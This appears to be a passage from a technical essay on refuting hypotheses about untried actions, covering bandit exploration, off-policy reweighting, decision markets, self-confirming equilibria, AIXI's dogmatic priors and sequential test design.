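Refuting a bundle of claims does not show whether its untested part is false. Someone can still hold the weaker hypothesis that the second lever succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time and the first may do anything. No data from the first lever can refute this hypothesis. An agent that chooses actions by its surviving hypotheses may therefore discard a bundle and keep acting on the same false claim about the second lever.

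### Assumptions that link actions

Evidence can carry over from one action to another if the two share a parameter. Suppose we know from a machine's design that the success rates of its two levers add up to 1. The claim that the second lever succeeds at most 20 per cent of the time then implies that the first succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Sceptic can test this by betting on the first lever's results. If that lever really succeeds half the time, Sceptic can refute the claim about the second after about 13 pulls of the first.

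Sceptic has shown only that the claim and the link cannot both be true. Someone who trusts the design has to give up the claim, but anyone willing to give up the link can keep it. The record doesn't show which of the two is false. The link is partly about the second lever, so it cannot be tested either as long as nobody pulls that lever. Support for the link has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the mechanism or trials on similar machines.

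Weaker assumptions about how untried actions relate to tried ones support weaker conclusions. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes work that puts bounds on the value of untried actions by assuming that reward changes smoothly. Suppose a drug's success rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per milligram, and doctors have found a rate of 60 per cent at 10 milligrams, the highest dose tried. The rate at 12 milligrams then lies between 50 and 70 per cent. The result at 10 milligrams can therefore refute a claim that the rate at 12 milligrams is 90 per cent, but not a claim that it is 65 per cent.

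A more severe gap arises when a fixed cutoff decides who gets a treatment, as when a college gives scholarships to everyone above a certain exam score and nobody below it. According to *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025), researchers previously knew how to find the average effect over all students only under strong linearity assumptions. The paper shows that much weaker restrictions are enough, but notes that if nobody receives the treatment, the average effect cannot be found without further assumptions.

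Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determine whether such links can make up for never experimenting when the agent is a greedy learner. The learner has a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which gives a mean reward for every arm. In each round it picks the function that best fits the rewards so far and pulls the arm with the highest mean reward under that function.

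The result depends on whether the list of candidate reward functions contains a decoy. A decoy is a false reward function that gives the correct mean reward for the arm it ranks highest, although that arm is not the best one. A learner that believes the decoy pulls that arm and gets the mean reward it expects. Suppose arm A gives 0.5 on average and arm B gives 0.9. If the list also contains a function under which A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.1, that function is a decoy. If the two mean rewards add up to 1.4 under every function on the list, there is no decoy, because learning A's mean reward reveals B's.

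The greedy learner's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time if there is no decoy. If there is one, and the learner starts with one noisy sample of each arm, it has a positive but possibly very small chance of pulling the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where the reward is a linear function of an arm's features. It can succeed if a new situation arrives each round, the situations are varied enough and the reward function is linear, because the arm the learner favours then keeps changing.

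### Testing one policy on another policy's data

Some claims concern a whole policy. Suppose an agent pulls the first lever with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and someone claims that choosing between them by tossing a fair coin would earn at most 0.5 per round on average. The agent has never followed the coin-tossing policy, but we can still test the claim against its record.

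The method is to reweight the rewards. Let $b(a)$ be the probability with which the agent takes action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the probability under the target policy, and $r$ the reward. Multiplying each reward by the importance weight $\pi(a)/b(a)$ gives

$$E\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,r\right] = \sum_a b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,E[r \mid a] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,E[r \mid a],$$

which is the target policy's expected reward. In the example, the weights are $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for the first lever and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for the second. If the levers succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the weighted rewards average $0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65$, as they should.

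Sceptic can also bet on the weighted reward. With $w$ for the weight, the payoff $1 + 0.3\,(wr - 0.5)$ is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. For these two levers, capital grows by about 0.017 nats per round and reaches 20 after about 174 rounds. If the agent had followed the coin-tossing policy itself, Sceptic would have needed only about 66 rounds. Unlike the earlier bets, the weighted bet requires the agent to choose with the stated probabilities, because it is fair only on average over the agent's choices.

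The calculation fails if the target policy uses an action the agent never takes. The usual condition, called overlap, is that the agent's policy must give positive probability to every action the target policy might take in the same situation. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states it in this form. If the agent only pulls the first lever, the weighted rewards average 0.4 but omit the second lever's contribution. The target policy could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the second lever's rewards.

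Overlap can hold formally and still be too small to use. The weights multiply over several rounds, so a test of a claim about pulling the second lever ten times in a row depends on runs that occur once in ten billion and carry a weight of ten billion. Analysts often cap or discard extreme weights, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this typically changes the population the estimate describes, or avoids a definite answer for the cases without data. Neither helps someone who wants to know about those cases.

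Reweighting also requires that the agent's choices depended only on recorded information and independent chance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of doctors, whose records must contain all the information relevant to the outcome that they used to choose a treatment. If they judged partly by how ill a patient looked but did not record this, reweighting can give a wrong answer however large the overlap.

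### Refunded bets in decision markets

The same problem arises when people bet real money. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the outcome of each available action before someone chooses among them. After the choice, bets on the other actions have no outcome to settle them, so the market cancels those bets and returns the stakes. For Sceptic, a refund is a payoff of 1, the same payoff the twin bettor collected wherever the two hypotheses disagreed.

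Refunding bets on actions that are not taken gives experts a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she improved only the forecast for A. She does better by pushing B's figure below 70 per cent. The manager then hires A, she collects her reward for correcting A's forecast, and nobody finds out that she misrepresented B, because B is never hired.

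Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had shown that no scoring rule can prevent this manipulation if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that can rule out an action completely. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision maker is certain not to take. Any report has the same expected score for both experts. The expert whose honest report has the lower expected score could therefore do better by copying the other's report, and if the scores are equal, either could copy the other without loss. At least one expert thus has no strict incentive to be honest.

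The remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen. The market then pays for the forecast on the chosen action, dividing the score by the probability of choosing that action. An expert's expected score becomes the sum of what she would earn in separate markets on every action, so an expert who considers only a single report again does best by being honest. Dividing by the probability is a form of importance weighting and has the same drawback. If a forecasting market for one action could cost its sponsor at most 100 dollars, and the decision maker takes that action with probability 1 per cent, the loss can reach 10,000 dollars. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the decision maker gets closer to always taking the best action. The decision maker must also be willing to actually hire the developer with the worse forecast.

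### A rational agent that never checks

A sensible agent can have reason to leave an important claim untested. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5 per round. A second arm gives 0.9 per round with prior probability $q$ and 0.1 otherwise, and one trial reveals which. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one round later counts for 0.9 times as much.

Staying with the known arm for ever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. If the agent tries the second arm and it turns out to be good, the agent stays with it and collects $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. If it turns out to be bad, the agent gets 0.1 once and then goes back, for a total of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$. Trying is therefore better if

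$$9q + 4.6\,(1-q) > 5, \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

An agent with $q = 0.05$ values a trial at 4.82, which is less than 5, so it declines. It learns nothing about the second arm by declining, so its probability stays at 0.05 and it never tries the arm. If the arm is in fact good, the agent forgoes 0.4 in every round, worth 4 in discounted terms, and never observes anything surprising. Declining is still the right choice given its beliefs, because a 5 per cent chance of gaining 4 is an expected gain of 0.2, while a 95 per cent chance of losing 0.4 is an expected loss of 0.38.

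The threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient. For a discount factor $\gamma$ it is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is 1/3 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 1/11 at 0.9 and 1/101 at 0.99. It stays above zero for every $\gamma$ below 1, so any agent with such a discount factor can hold a false belief that it will never find worth checking. The famished bird in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is the extreme case of impatience. It always steps on the lever that currently looks best, and may stay on a worse one forever.

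Real trials are noisy, so even an agent that experiments can end up wrong. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can charge any of a finite number of prices and sees how customers respond only to the price it charges. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. A few unlucky results at the better price can lead the seller to abandon it, and after that it gets no new evidence about that price. Two sellers with identical customers can settle on different prices, with neither seeing any reason to try the other's.

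*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) quantifies this with simulations of a Bayesian agent that maximizes its discounted reward. A known arm gives a reward of 0, and a new arm gives either 1 or −1. Effectiveness is the discounted share of rounds in which the agent uses the arm that is actually better.

| Believed mean of the new arm at the start | True mean | Discount factor | Effectiveness |
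|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.965 |

An agent that overestimates the new arm, as in the first two rows, tries it and eventually discovers its mistake, but an agent that underestimates it may never try it, as in the two rows with an effectiveness of zero. The fourth row is less clear-cut than its 0.506 suggests. Under the simulation's stopping rule, this agent gives up on the new arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. The arm actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is still $0.4/0.6$, or two in three. So although this agent is patient enough to experiment, it ends up on the worse arm for ever in two runs out of three.

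Groups have an additional problem, because a customer who tries an unfamiliar product bears the risk while later customers who read the review get most of the benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that in a wide variety of such settings, the group provably has a positive chance of settling on a worse option and ceasing to explore.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

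*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play actually follows. Beliefs about what would happen off the path can be wrong, and no player ever sees anything that contradicts them, because the players' own actions keep those beliefs untested. If beliefs had to be correct in every situation, including those that never arise, this would be a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion in game theory.

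The later paper by Fudenberg and Levine includes a simple model of inflation. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation, and the public's response then determines unemployment. The policy maker gets 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. Unemployment will be low either way, so low inflation would earn 3 points. But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment and would therefore earn only 1 point. So it chooses high inflation, earns 2, and sees low unemployment every time, as it expected.

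Accidental experiments do not always help. In another of their examples, an agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors or make them compete. Occasionally one country refuses to grant monopolies while the other still grants them. The investor moves all its money to the other country, and the agency's economists record a welfare of zero for competition, against an average of 3.3 for monopoly. If both countries chose competition, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and welfare would be 4 in each. The economists make a false linking assumption when they treat data on one country choosing competition alone as data on both choosing it.

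Untested beliefs can lose people money. Fudenberg and Levine point to laboratory games in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. Most of the research has focused on responders, who knowingly give up money when they reject stingy offers. Proposers lose money too, because they do not know which other offers responders would have accepted and could find out only by trying them. The proposers' losses were three to five times as large as the responders'.

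Self-confirming equilibrium fits a single agent in an unknown environment, with nature as the other player. Fudenberg and Levine note that if a player has to learn the probabilities of nature's moves, a self-confirming equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium even in a two-player game. The original work stated theorems on when the two have the same outcome, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of them.

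Very patient players will test their beliefs about what happens one step off the path, because a discovery stays valuable for so long. Fudenberg and Levine report that even among these players, beliefs about what happens two or more steps off the path can survive. For example, the Code of Hammurabi judged some accusations by whether a person survived in the river, on the theory that the guilty were more likely to drown. People could test this theory only after a crime and an accusation, and a law that deters crime makes both rare. If the code had instead relied on lightning to strike the guilty, any criminal could have discovered the error by committing one crime.

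### A prior that punishes every deviation

In these examples the agent has a particular false belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the problem extends to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Even with this prior, experience may not correct the agent's initial bias.

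In pure prediction, the observations don't depend on what the predictor believes. A universal predictor of a deterministic computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and choosing a different universal prior of the standard kind changes that limit only by a constant. AIXI's observations depend on its actions, so it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, the value of other actions.

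Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Values are discounted averages of rewards, so they also lie between 0 and 1. A universal mixture is the environment that results from averaging all environments with the weights of a universal prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ such that the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one for an agent with the prior $\xi'$ after every history that is consistent with $\pi$ and at which $\pi$ has a value above $\varepsilon$ under $\xi$.

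The proof builds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, every observation has the same probability under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so the agent's probability for $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and its probability for $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, so the agent keeps following it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it will follow $\pi$ as long as doing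 so is worth more than 0.01.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because it can make the agent follow any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. The agent may deviate only if it expects very little reward from continuing to follow $\pi$. They also show that for every computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly the same as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable.

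The proof requires $\xi$ to belong to the class of environments that the prior covers. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), removes this requirement by pairing each environment in the class with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The new prior gives each copy far more weight than its original.

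The theorem shows that some universal priors are dogmatic, but not how common they are. Avoiding them by choice is difficult, because a universal prior depends on a reference computer and there is no accepted way to pick a natural one. The agent also can't discover from its own record that its prior is dogmatic, since every observation fits. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends a component such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Such an agent will occasionally deviate from the policy. Unless deviating really does lead to hell, the agent can then receive a positive reward, which has probability zero under $\nu$ and so refutes it at every level.

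## How much exploration does refutation take, and what does it cost?

An agent that sometimes takes an action it does not favour can refute false claims about that action. How long this takes depends on how many trials the refutation needs and how often the agent tries the action. In the earlier coin example, a bettor who knew the right bet needed about 13.4 trials to refute an exaggerated success rate at the 5 per cent level. Now suppose the same claim concerns an action the agent takes only when it explores.

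### Exploration schedules

An agent that explores in a random 1 per cent of rounds needs about 1,340 rounds to get 13.4 trials. It never stops exploring, so if the action is poor, it loses reward in one round out of a hundred for ever. It could lose less reward by exploring less and less often. The table compares four exploration schedules.

| Probability of exploring in round $t$ | Round at which the expected number of trials reaches 13.4 | Expected trials in the first million rounds |
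|---|---|---|
| $1/100$ | 1,340 | 10,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 55 | 2,000 |
| $1/t$ | 380,000 | 14.4 |
| $1/t^2$ | never | 1.64 |

The $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule reaches that point much sooner than the constant one and still explores less over a million rounds, because it does much of its exploring at the start. Under the $1/t$ schedule, the expected number of trials by round $n$ is about $\ln n + 0.58$, so raising it by one takes about 2.7 times as many rounds in total.

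Under the $1/t^2$ schedule, the expected number of trials stays below 1.65 however long the agent runs. The agent always explores in round 1, and the probability that it never explores again is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\frac12.$$

The bet from the coin example multiplies capital by at most 2.5 per trial, so it needs at least four trials to reach 20. The probability that this agent ever makes four trials is under 2 per cent, and in all other runs the false claim is never refuted.

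The Borel–Cantelli lemmas show when an agent will explore infinitely often. Let $p_t$ be the probability of exploring in round $t$. If the $p_t$ have a finite sum, the agent explores only finitely many times, with probability 1. This is because the probability that it explores at all after round $n$ is at most the sum of the later $p_t$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the sum is infinite and the agent decides independently in each round, it explores infinitely often with probability 1. The probability that it never explores from round $n$ to round $m$ is the product of the factors $1-p_t$, which is at most $e^{-(p_n+\dots+p_m)}$ and so goes to zero as $m$ grows. Lévy extended the rule to agents whose exploration probabilities depend on what they have seen. With probability 1, such an agent explores infinitely often if and only if its exploration probabilities in that run have an infinite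 sum.

Infinitely many trials are enough to refute the claim if the true success rate is fixed at 0.5. The logarithm of capital then rises by 0.223 per trial on average, so by the law of large numbers it eventually passes any threshold. Sceptic doesn't need to know the true rate. *Peeking with PEAK* (Cho, Gan and Kallus, 2024) uses a bet proportional to the difference between the average result so far and the claimed mean. It proves that on a single source with a fixed mean, capital grows without limit against any wrong value, with probability 1. The result for several arms requires an extra condition on how the agent samples them.

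Refutation can take an extremely long time even when it is certain to happen eventually. Under the $1/t$ schedule, the probability that the agent has not made a second trial by round $n$ is $1/n$. This probability falls so slowly that the expected wait for the second trial is infinite, and so is the expected wait for refutation.

An agent can avoid this element of chance by fixing its exploratory rounds in advance. Herbert Robbins proposed such a scheme for two arms in 1952, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) recounts. The agent pulls the arm with the better average so far, except in a sparse set of preset rounds, when it pulls the arm it has sampled less often. Its average reward per round then approaches that of the better arm. If the preset rounds are the perfect squares, for example, they make up only 1,000 of the first million.

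### Chernoff's choice of experiments

An agent can also save trials by choosing more informative ones. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992; first published in 1959) addresses how a scientist should choose the next experiment, starting with tentative ones and forming a more definite idea of the theory as data come in.

The evidence that an experiment supplies against a rival hypothesis again grows at the rate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may be large for one rival and zero for another. The scientist is finished only when every rival has failed, so the slowest refutation determines the total time. Let $q_e$ be the share of trials that go to experiment $e$, and let $\nu_e$ and $\lambda_e$ be the distributions of its results under the truth and under a rival $\lambda$. The best design achieves the rate

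$$D^* = \max_q \min_\lambda \sum_e q_e\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_e\,\|\,\lambda_e).$$

*Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes this quantity as the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player picks the mix of experiments and the other picks the rival hypothesis that is hardest to refute.

Suppose an inspector has two machines, neither of them faulty, and wants to refute the hypotheses "only the first is faulty" and "only the second is faulty". Each inspection of the first machine yields an average of 0.2 nats of evidence against the first hypothesis, and each inspection of the second yields 0.05 nats against the second. If the inspector divides the inspections equally, evidence against the second hypothesis grows at only 0.025 nats per inspection, and reaching 3.00 nats takes 120 inspections. The best design gives four fifths of the inspections to the second machine, because it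 is harder to judge. Evidence against each hypothesis then grows at 0.04 nats per inspection, and 75 inspections are enough. For problems of this form, *Testing for Anomalies* (2020) proves that the best rate is $1/(1/D_1+1/D_2+\dots)$, where $D_i$ is the rate for machine $i$ when it gets all the inspections.

The best design depends on which hypothesis is true, and the scientist doesn't know that. Under Chernoff's rule, as *Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes* (2017) presents it, the scientist finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far and draws the next experiment at random from the design that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The rule is asymptotically optimal as the permitted error probability goes to zero, according to *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014). Chernoff's proof covered finitely many possible states of the world,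 and Albert (1961) extended it to infinitely many in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

In the early rounds, the best-fitting hypothesis may be false. If the experiments the rule chooses for that hypothesis cannot distinguish it from the truth, the scientist may never find the mistake. Chernoff's analysis rules this out by assuming what *Active Sampling of Multiple Sources for Sequential Estimation* (2022) calls uniformly distinguishable hypotheses. Without that assumption, the scientist can run each experiment occasionally even when the rule would not choose it, on a schedule like Robbins's.

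*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) compared several tests with their theoretical limits on sample size, using data from a marketing experiment. In that experiment, 18.28 per cent of customers who got an e-mail visited the shop's site, against 10.62 per cent of the others. Wald's classical sequential test, which needs the two rates in advance, used 2 to 14 per cent more observations than the limit across the site-visit and purchase data. A test that was not given the rates used 18 to 62 per cent more. With the error probability guaranteed to be at most 10 per cent, two adaptive algorithms for identifying the most accurate of several trained models took 9 to 15 times as many samples as the limit. Most of the excess arose because the stopping rules were so strict that the actual error rate was far below 10 per cent.

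### The price for an agent that wants reward

Chernoff's rate counts every trial equally, but an agent that wants reward loses more of it on some trials than on others. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied how to sample from several populations, or arms, to maximize the expected sum of the results in the long run. Suppose one arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and the agent knows neither probability. Each pull of the second arm yields 0.1 fewer successes on average than a pull of the first.

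The agent could avoid this cost by never pulling the second arm, but it would then do very badly whenever the second arm was the better one. The Lai–Robbins bound therefore applies to uniformly good agents, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds $T$, whatever the arms' success rates are. For large $T$, such an agent must on average pull the worse arm at least about

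$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.6)}$$

times. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.4)\approx 0.0204$, and $\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.8$. Over a million rounds, the agent therefore needs roughly 680 pulls of the worse arm, which cost it about 68 successes.

These pulls supply the evidence against a rival hypothesis under which the second arm is the best, with a success rate just above 0.6. The first arm succeeds with probability 0.6 under both hypotheses, so pulling it doesn't help distinguish them. If the rival were true, a uniformly good agent would pull the second arm in nearly every round. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it would neglect that arm in more than half of the rounds is only about $1/T$ (more exactly, below $T^{p-1}$ for every positive $p$, once $T$ is large). In the true environment, the same agent almost always neglects the second arm, so in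 effect it has refuted the rival at a level of about $1/T$. This takes $\ln T$ nats of evidence, and each pull of the second arm supplies 0.0204 nats.

Refuting the rival at the 5 per cent level would take only about 147 pulls, but that level is too lax for a long run. Suppose the agent permanently abandons the second arm once it refutes, at that level, the claim that the arm succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time. If the arm's true rate is 0.61, the agent has up to a 5 per cent chance of abandoning it and then losing an average of 0.01 successes per round. The expected loss could reach 500 successes over a million rounds and would grow in proportion to $T$. At a level of $1/T$, the expected loss from this error is at most 0.01 successes, however long the run.

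The bound holds only in the limit of large $T$, so 680 is only a guide. Balsubramani ran standard algorithms on ten arms built from film ratings, where a pull succeeds if the viewer gave the film at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, the asymptotically optimal algorithms had only 53 to 81 per cent of the regret given by the bound's formula. UCB1, which is not asymptotically optimal, had about four times the regret given by the formula. A weaker inequality in the same paper holds at every horizon. It guarantees that an agent pulls the worse arm at least 108 times on average if its regret over a million rounds is at most 100, both with the arms above and in a rival environment where the second arm's rate is 0.62.

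An agent has to know the success rates to set a forced schedule that reaches the limit. The schedule would have to explore with probability about $49/t$ to supply the required pulls for these two arms, and more often for arms that are closer together. Rules based on upper confidence bounds instead adjust the amount of exploration to the data, and Lai shows in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that they are asymptotically optimal.

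### When a poor action is the informative one

The Lai–Robbins bound treats the arms as unrelated, so only pulls of an arm can provide evidence about it. Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai generalized it in 1997 to environments in which one action can be informative about another. *Asymptotically Optimal Strategies For Combinatorial Semi-Bandits in Polynomial Time* (2021) traces the result to their work on controlled Markov chains, where the agent's actions also affect the state of the environment. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) states the version for arms. For a uniformly good agent, regret is eventually at least about $c\ln T$, where $c$ is the solution of a minimization problem:

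$$c=\min_{\eta\ge 0}\sum_a \eta_a\Delta_a \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \eta_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\lambda_a)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every rival } \lambda.$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the expected reward lost by one pull of arm $a$, and $\eta_a\ln T$ is the number of times the agent pulls it. The rivals are the environments in which some other arm is best but the truly best arm gives the same results as in the true environment. Environments in which the truly best arm gives different results need no extra exploration, because the agent pulls that arm in almost every round and refutes them by doing so.

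Suppose the agent whose levers have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 can also read a gauge instead of pulling a lever. A reading yields no reward, so the agent loses 0.6 successes on average, but it gains 1 nat of evidence about which lever is better. Pulling the second lever loses 0.1 successes on average and supplies 0.0204 nats, which is a loss of $0.1/0.0204\approx 4.9$ successes per nat. The plan that loses the fewest successes is to explore only with the gauge, about 14 times in a million rounds, losing about 8 successes instead of 68. This saving depends on the assumption that links the gauge to the levers.

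The gauge is never the best option, so an agent that tries only actions that might be the best will never use it. *The End of Optimism* (2016) finds the same conflict between information and reward in linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its known features. In one of its examples, pulling a poor arm makes it easy to tell which of two others is better. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (2017) gives an algorithm that attains the lower bound for structured problems, but the algorithm has to solve a version of the minimization problem as it learns, which can be hard when there are very many actions.

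### SPRUCE

In Sandoval and colleagues' setting, the experimenter wants to refute a bundle of claims quickly and doesn't care about reward. Refuting one claim is enough, so the best policy is simpler than Chernoff's. The experimenter needs only the arm that makes capital grow fastest, because no mixture of arms does better.

Their algorithm, SPRUCE (Sublinear Portfolio Regret Upper Confidence Estimation), searches for that arm. It first pulls every arm once. Before each later pull, it calculates the average logarithmic growth that the best fixed bet would have achieved on each arm's past results. It then adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average, as UCB1 does, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

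The best bet in hindsight is illegitimate because nobody knew it at the time. SPRUCE corrects for this with a result about universal portfolios, which spread the stake over all fixed mixtures of the available bets. If each bet mixes a single gamble with keeping the money, the universal portfolio's capital after $n$ pulls of an arm is at least the best capital in hindsight divided by $2\sqrt{n+1}$. SPRUCE reports this lower bound, so the usual limit on false refutations applies. The correction is substantial at first. After 100 pulls of one arm, it divides capital by about 20, the factor by which a bettor must multiply the initial stake to refute a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

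The optimality theorem is about the long-run growth rate of capital. With probability 1, the logarithm of capital divided by the number of rounds converges to the highest expected growth per round that any arm and any fixed mixture of the available bets can give. No other strategy with the same available bets has a higher limiting growth rate, even if it is given the best arm and the best bet from the start and can use the past results of arms that nobody pulled.

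If $G$ is the highest growth rate, every strategy in the class needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/G$ rounds on average to reject the hypothesis. SPRUCE matches this bound in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero, because its search adds relatively little to the total when rejection requires a lot of evidence.

Sandoval and colleagues also prove that the expected number of pulls of each less informative arm grows only logarithmically, but the constants in the bound are large. Suppose the best arm's growth rate exceeds another arm's by 0.223 nats and no bet can multiply capital by more than 5. With ordinary settings for the algorithm ($\gamma=3$ and $\zeta=1$ in the paper's notation), the bound is still about 300,000 pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds.

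SPRUCE performed much better in simulation than this bound suggests. In a simulated trial of several versions of a treatment against a control, at a significance level of 0.001, its average time to rejection was about 44 per cent of the time needed by experimenters who took the versions in turn or picked them at random. All of them used the same formula for capital, so the difference came from how they chose versions.

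### When an adversary can hide the difference

The bounds for bandits and the optimality results for SPRUCE assume that each arm's results are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If only a credal set describes an arm, an adversary can change the arm's distribution from one trial to the next. The effect on the waiting time depends on whether the credal sets of the truth and of the false claim overlap.

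Suppose the claim is again that an arm succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, and the adversary can vary its true rate between 0.4 and 0.6. The adversary slows Sceptic down most by keeping the rate at 0.6. Sceptic can prepare for this with a bet that multiplies capital by 2 after a failure and by 0.75 after a success. Capital then grows by at least 0.105 nats per trial on average whatever the adversary does, so the adversary cannot prevent refutation. If the rate stays at 0.6, capital reaches 20 in about 29 trials.

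If the true rate may vary between 0.5 and 1, no such minimum exists. The adversary can keep the rate at 0.8 for any length of time, and the claim is correct during that time. A Sceptic who keeps making the original coin bet meanwhile loses 0.193 nats per trial on average. If the rate falls to 0.5 after 1,000 trials, Sceptic needs about 864 more trials to recover the losses and another 13.4 to reach 20.

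Sceptic can greatly reduce this delay by dividing the starting stake among bettors who start at different times. The bettor who starts at trial $k$ gets a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. These shares add up to 1, and the combined bet is still legitimate. The bettor who starts at trial 1,001 has about a millionth of the stake and must gain an extra 13.8 nats to compensate, so the total reaches 20 after about 75 trials at the lower rate. An agent that relies on this arm in every round would get about 23 fewer successes than the promised rate implies before refuting the claim.

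The delay is far longer for an action that the agent avoids, because only exploration can then reveal a change. Suppose the claim is that the action succeeds at most 20 per cent of the time, and this is true for 1,000 rounds before the rate rises to 50 per cent. By symmetry, Sceptic again needs about 13.4 trials at the new rate, even with a fresh stake. An agent that explores in 1 per cent of rounds will make that many trials in about 1,340 rounds. Under the $1/t$ schedule, the expected number of new trials reaches 13.4 only after more than 650 million rounds. To notice late changes within a reasonable time, an agent has to keep exploring at a steady rate. If the action stays poor, the loss from exploring then grows in proportion to time instead of its logarithm.

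## Which untested hypotheses does an agent need to test?

However much an agent explores, countless false hypotheses about its untried actions remain unrefuted, and it would lose a great deal of reward by testing them all. Most of them make no difference to what the agent should do. Suppose a familiar lever succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the agent has never pulled a second one. The agent doesn't need to know whether the second lever succeeds 10 or 40 per cent of the time, because it should leave that lever alone in either case. But the hypothesis that the second lever succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time matters, because if it is true, the agent is losing reward in every round. An agent that wants reward therefore needs to test only the hypotheses whose guaranteed value is higher than the reward it now gets.

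### The optimistic rule

Optimism turns this idea into a rule.

1. Among the hypotheses that Sceptic has not refuted, the agent takes the one with the highest guaranteed value.
2. The agent follows the policy that secures this value if the hypothesis is true.
3. Sceptic bets against the hypothesis on what the agent observes.
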